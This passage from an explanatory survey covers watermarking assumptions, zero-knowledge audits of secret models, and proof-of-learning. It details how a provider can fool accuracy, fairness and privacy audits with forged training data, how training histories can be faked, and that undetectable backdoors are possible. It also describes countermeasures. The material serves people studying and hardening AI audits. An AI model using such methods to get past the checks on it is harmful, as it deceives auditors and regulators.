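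The theorem is consistent with the robustness proofs because those proofs cover only a limited number of edits. An attacker who follows Zhang and colleagues' procedure goes far beyond any such limit, editing until little of the original is left. An unforgeable watermark must not flag the resulting text, because flagging a text far from anything the model wrote would count as a false accusation. Certificates for image classifiers also cover only limited changes to the input.

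Zhang and colleagues still see uses for weaker watermarks. A company can use them to keep its own model's output out of future training data. They also make cheating less convenient, although they don't stop someone determined to remove them.

### When the assumptions change

The proofs rest on assumptions that can turn out to be false. In an early version of their paper, Christ and Gunn assumed that the planted XOR problem was hard at sizes where other researchers had shown it wasn't. After an anonymous reviewer noticed, they chose different sizes and kept all their results. Their other proof relies only on LPN and was unaffected.

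LPN has long withstood attacks, but it lacks a type of hardness proof that some related problems have. Researchers have proved that solving random cases of a similar problem, used in lattice cryptography, would also solve the hardest cases of another well-studied problem. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes finding such a proof for LPN as a central open question. Existing results cover only limited amounts of noise.

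In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted a much better-known conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Christ and Gunn's proofs don't assume this, and they don't need LPN to take exponential time either. Liu and Yu explain in *A Non-heuristic Approach to Time-space Tradeoffs and Optimizations for BKW* that an algorithm from 2003 already solves LPN with n hidden bits in roughly 2^(n/log n) steps. Christ and Gunn's stronger assumption is that solving LPN takes more than about 2^√n steps. For 10,000 hidden bits, the two exponents are about 750 and 100, ignoring constant factors.

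A faster method for 3-SAT could still threaten LPN if someone found a compact way to translate LPN into 3-SAT. The direct translation turns n hidden bits into around n² variables, because each sum covers about half of the hidden bits and needs extra variables to add them up. A method that takes less than exponential time in n² variables may be slower than trying all 2^n hidden strings, so the refutation doesn't break LPN through the direct translation.

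On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. That cryptography relies mostly on problems other than LPN. A weakness in one of those problems would not necessarily affect LPN, but it could affect other parts of a watermark. If a signature scheme failed, the owner of Lin and colleagues' watermark could switch to another scheme. The 2023 watermark is even easier to repair because it works with any one-way function.

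Owners of pseudorandom codes have fewer alternatives. Christ and colleagues cite two proofs that nobody can build these codes using public-key encryption, or many other standard tools, as a ready-made component. If the LPN assumption failed, they would have to turn to newer assumptions such as the permuted codes conjecture, which cryptographers have had much less time to attack.

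## Zero-knowledge proofs that a model passed an audit

A company may have to show that its model is accurate or fair without publishing the model. For example, an insurer may need to show a regulator that its model decides claims correctly while keeping the model secret from competitors. It can do this with commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. Unlike a watermark, these tools don't change the model's output.

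### How an insurer proves what its hidden model does

To commit to a model, the insurer combines the model's weights with a long random string, hashes the result and gives the hash to the auditor. The commitment is "hiding" if the hash reveals nothing about the model, and "binding" if the insurer can't later claim to have committed to a different one. Hiding requires the random string, because otherwise anyone who suspected the insurer of using a particular public model could hash that model and compare. Binding comes from the hash function's collision resistance, because to switch models the insurer would need two inputs with the same hash.

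A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose an insurer has a secret number, 7. The insurer calculates 2^7 = 128, divides by 23, and publishes the remainder, 13. If the numbers were hundreds of digits long, nobody could feasibly work out the secret from the remainder.

To prove that it knows the secret, the insurer picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 3, and sends 2^3 = 8. The auditor then flips a coin and asks either for the random number or for its sum with the secret. If the auditor asks for the sum, the insurer answers 10, and the auditor checks that 2^10 and 8 × 13 leave the same remainder, which is 12. (The insurer subtracts 11 from any sum above 10, which doesn't affect the check.)

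An insurer that doesn't know the secret can prepare for one of the two questions but not both, so the auditor has a one-half chance of catching it in each round. Its chance of passing all 128 rounds is 2^−128. The auditor never gets both answers in the same round, and either answer alone is a random number. Proofs about models use more complex random checks to cover all the additions and multiplications the model performs.

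An audit could then take four steps:

1. The auditor sends the insurer a set of claims with the correct decisions.
2. The insurer commits to its model.
3. The insurer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model decides at least 95 percent of these claims correctly.
4. Once the model is in use, the insurer sends each customer a decision with a proof that the committed model made it.

The fourth step stops the insurer from passing the audit with one model and deciding claims with another.

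### An honestly trained model that fails on new claims

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that an insurer can follow all four steps and still use a terrible model. The insurer sees the auditor's claims before committing to a model, so it can tailor its training data to them.

The main example is a decision tree, a model that applies a series of tests, such as whether the amount is above $2,000, until it reaches a decision. Suppose the insurer wants to deny as many claims as possible. It puts every audit claim in the training data with the correct decision, then adds near-copies that differ slightly in one feature and labels them all "deny". If the audit includes a valid claim for $2,000 from a 45-year-old, the near-copies might include claims for $1,999 and $2,001, and claims from people aged 44.9 and 45.1. With 1,000 audit claims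 and 10 features, this takes 20,000 near-copies. The insurer then trains the tree in the standard way until it fits all the training data.

Luck and colleagues proved that the resulting tree decides every audit claim correctly, but approves a new claim only if all its features are very close to those of some audit claim. In tests on public datasets, they also used a version that mislabeled the near-copies and the rest of the training data. In one case, the tree was over 99 percent accurate on the audit data but under 30 percent accurate on fresh samples from the same source. When the aim was instead to deny claims, a tree trained on US census data denied nearly everyone outside the audit set.

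The attack also worked on XGBoost, which combines many trees, after the researchers added more copies of the audit data. It was weaker against neural networks. On the census data, a network averaged 88.8 percent accuracy on the audit set and 69.8 percent on other data.

An extra proof that the insurer trained its model correctly wouldn't help, because the insurer did train it correctly. The auditor could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the training data statistically resembles the audit data, but the insurer can pass such tests by adding many more copies of the audit claims to the training data. Two standard tests, which compare averages and spreads, should flag about 5 percent of honest datasets by chance, yet they never flagged a forged one. Such a close match might make an auditor suspicious, but the insurer could avoid this by adding fewer copies.

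### Fairness and privacy audits

The same method can defeat a fairness audit. One common measure, demographic parity, compares how often a model gives a favorable answer to two groups, such as men and women. If it approves 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women, the gap is 15 percentage points. Luck and colleagues labeled the audit records at random, so that both groups had similar approval rates, and labeled the near-copies by sex. The resulting trees had a gap close to zero on the audit data and close to 100 points on other data.

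A company can attack a proof of differential privacy without any audit data. Confidential-DPproof lets a company prove that it trained a model with the clipping and noise that differential privacy requires. Clipping and noise limit the influence of one record, but a company can weaken a person's protection by including their record many times. It might do this because less privacy can make a model more useful. Luck and colleagues measured only accuracy and fairness, so the case against the privacy proof is based on this argument alone.

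### Nine published schemes

Luck and colleagues examined nine published auditing schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to forged data.

| Scheme | Property | Vulnerable to forged data? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree proofs | Accuracy | If the audit data is public |
| zkCNN | Accuracy | If the audit data is public |
| ezDPS | Accuracy | If the audit data is public |
| Confidential-PROFITT | Fairness between groups | Yes |
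| P2NIA | Fairness between groups | Yes |
| Confidential-DPproof | Differential privacy | Yes |
| OATH | Fairness between groups | No |
| FairProof | Fairness to individuals | No |
| Trustless inference | Accuracy | No |

Some of the six schemes are more at fault than others. The first three papers in the table don't specify when the provider sees the audit data, but they suggest running their schemes on public datasets as one use. Confidential-PROFITT explicitly assumes that the provider commits to its real training data. In P2NIA, which doesn't use cryptographic proofs, the provider supplies both the test data and the model's answers, so it could invent the answers.

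None of these attacks breaks a proof system. The insurer correctly proved that its model is 99 percent accurate on the auditor's dataset, but the regulator wanted to know how accurate it would be on insurance claims that nobody had seen yet.

The three resistant schemes avoid the problem in different ways. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes OATH, which is vulnerable if the provider chooses the dataset for the first audit, but the auditor can also check fairness on the questions that customers later ask. FairProof gives each customer a guarantee about their own case, much as randomized smoothing does for a single image, so it can't show that a model is fair before anyone uses it. In the trustless inference scheme, the provider commits to its model before the client reveals the test data and loses a deposit if it can't prove the promised accuracy.

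### Committing before the auditor draws the data

Luck and colleagues turn this order into a general method. The insurer commits to its model first. The auditor then draws fresh claims at random, and the insurer proves how the committed model performs on them. Knowing the claims no longer helps the insurer because it can't change the model. The method doesn't require changes to existing proof systems, and the researchers say it would work for all three schemes that are vulnerable only when the data is public.

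They also give a security definition that covers new data. An insurer whose model meets the standard should pass, except with a small probability. The insurer must not be able to change the model after committing, and the auditor must learn nothing about the model except that it meets the standard. The new requirement is that a dishonest insurer can pass only if its committed model nearly meets the standard on the whole source of data, again except with a small probability.

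The definition includes the word "nearly" because the auditor sees only a sample. Suppose the standard is an error rate of at most 5 percent, and the auditor allows a margin of 1 percentage point. The auditor accepts a measured error of up to 6 percent and can conclude that the true error is at most 7 percent. With 40,000 samples, the chance of failing a model that meets the standard, or of passing one whose true error is above 7 percent, is below 0.1 percent. Luck and colleagues proved that a dishonest insurer's chance of passing is at most about the chance of a lucky sample plus the chance of cheating the proof system.

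### How many fresh samples an auditor needs

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far a random sample can mislead the auditor. If a model has true accuracy a, and its accuracy on n fresh samples is â, then

Pr[â ≥ a + δ] ≤ e^(−2nδ²).

For a margin of five percentage points, δ is 0.05 and the right side is e^(−0.005n). This is at most 2^−128 when

n ≥ 128 × ln 2 / 0.005 ≈ 17,745.

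With about 17,700 fresh samples, the chance that the audit overstates the model's accuracy by five points is therefore as small as the chance of guessing a 128-bit key on the first try. The inequality holds only if the insurer finalized the model without knowing the sample, so it gives no protection against the forged training data.

An auditor could accept a larger risk because the insurer gets only one try per audit and can't improve its odds with more computing power, whereas someone attacking a cipher can test keys in private. About 5,500 samples reduce the chance to 2^−40, or roughly one in a trillion. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes four times as many samples.

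The auditor also needs new data for each audit, because the insurer sees the claims while proving its model's accuracy on them. Secure multiparty computation could keep the claims hidden, but would add overhead. Proofs also usually take more computation to produce as the number of samples grows. *FairZK* (2025) reduces this computation by measuring fairness from the model's weights and summary information about the inputs, without a specific dataset. It produced proofs 3.1 to 1,789 times as fast as earlier approaches, but the result is useful only if the summary fits the people the model will serve.

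A proof that a model passed an audit covers only data from the source the auditor sampled. If the auditor tests an insurer's model on claims from one state and the insurer uses it in another, its accuracy may be very different. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) proposes proofs that a provider produces once and that give each user a guarantee about their own kind of data. The usual methods require the provider to take part in a new exchange for every check, which it may refuse to do.

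Someone also has to make sure the data is genuine. The scheme in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes authenticated training data and explicitly excludes providers who forge it. For privacy audits, Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, and the company could prove that every record has a different signer. This would stop the company from copying records, but they leave open how to do it efficiently and whether it would stop other forgeries.

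Even a large random sample can miss rare failures, and giving the auditor the whole model wouldn't remove this problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant flaws that inspection cannot find.

### Proving that someone did the training

An insurer may also want to prove that it trained its model itself, for example if a rival steals the model and claims to own it. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for this that draws on proof-of-work, in which someone solves a puzzle to show that they have used computing power. A typical puzzle is to find a number that, hashed together with a given text, produces an output starting with 20 zeros in binary. Finding one takes about a million attempts, but checking it takes a single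 hash.

In proof-of-learning, the owner saves the model's weights at regular intervals during training and records which data the model trained on after each save. A verifier starts from one saved set of weights, repeats the recorded steps, and checks whether the result matches the next saved set. A thief has only the final weights and would have to invent a believable training history. The owner encrypts and signs the record, so the thief can't copy it.

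The verifier can't require an exact match, because graphics processors introduce small random differences that build up. When Jia and colleagues repeated a whole CIFAR-10 training run with the same starting weights and data order, the new model was almost as far from the original as an unrelated one. Repeating a single step gave a difference of about 0.1 percent of that distance. The verifier therefore checks short stretches of training and accepts any difference below a tolerance. To save work, it checks only the largest changes in each pass through the data, since a thief who joins two unrelated training histories leaves a large jump.

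The security of proof-of-work rests on hash functions that cryptographers have studied for decades. Jia and colleagues had no reduction to a similarly well-studied problem. They argued for the conjecture that working backward from the final weights takes at least as much computation as training, but said they knew of no way to prove it. The conjecture also covers only one way of faking a training history.

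Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) reported false histories that took much less computation to produce than training did. Some of the original designers replied in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They couldn't get one attack to work, and another required the attacker to choose how often the owner saved the weights, which the verifier decides. But they agreed that the method was insecure, and they found attacks that were more reliable and took less computation.

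In one of these attacks, the thief picks random starting weights and draws a straight line from them to the stolen weights, without working backward through training. Suppose the distance is 50 and the thief places 5,000 fake sets of saved weights along the line, each 0.01 from the last. The thief also records a learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. This rate is so small that repeating the steps hardly changes the weights, so the verifier's result differs from the next saved set by about 0.01. If the tolerance is 0.1, every step passes, even if the recorded data is random.

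The other attack exploits how the verifier chooses which changes to check. If the verifier checks the five largest in each pass, the thief performs five large, genuine training steps and invents the rest. Jia and colleagues foresaw this problem and suggested adding some random checks.

Fang and colleagues stopped all the known attacks by making the tolerance depend on the size of each change. In the example, the verifier's own change is almost zero, so the tolerance is too, and a difference of 0.01 fails. They could not prove that this would stop future attacks, and concluded that a proof would require a better understanding of how training works, including whether knowing the final weights makes it easier to construct a valid history.

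Other researchers have returned to cryptographic proofs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) traces this work and explains that training is harder to prove than a single answer because the proof must also cover the gradients, the random choice of data and the training program's internal state. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a method based on hashing that needs less computation, in which a dishonest trainer's chance of success depends on how much computation is used to produce the proof.
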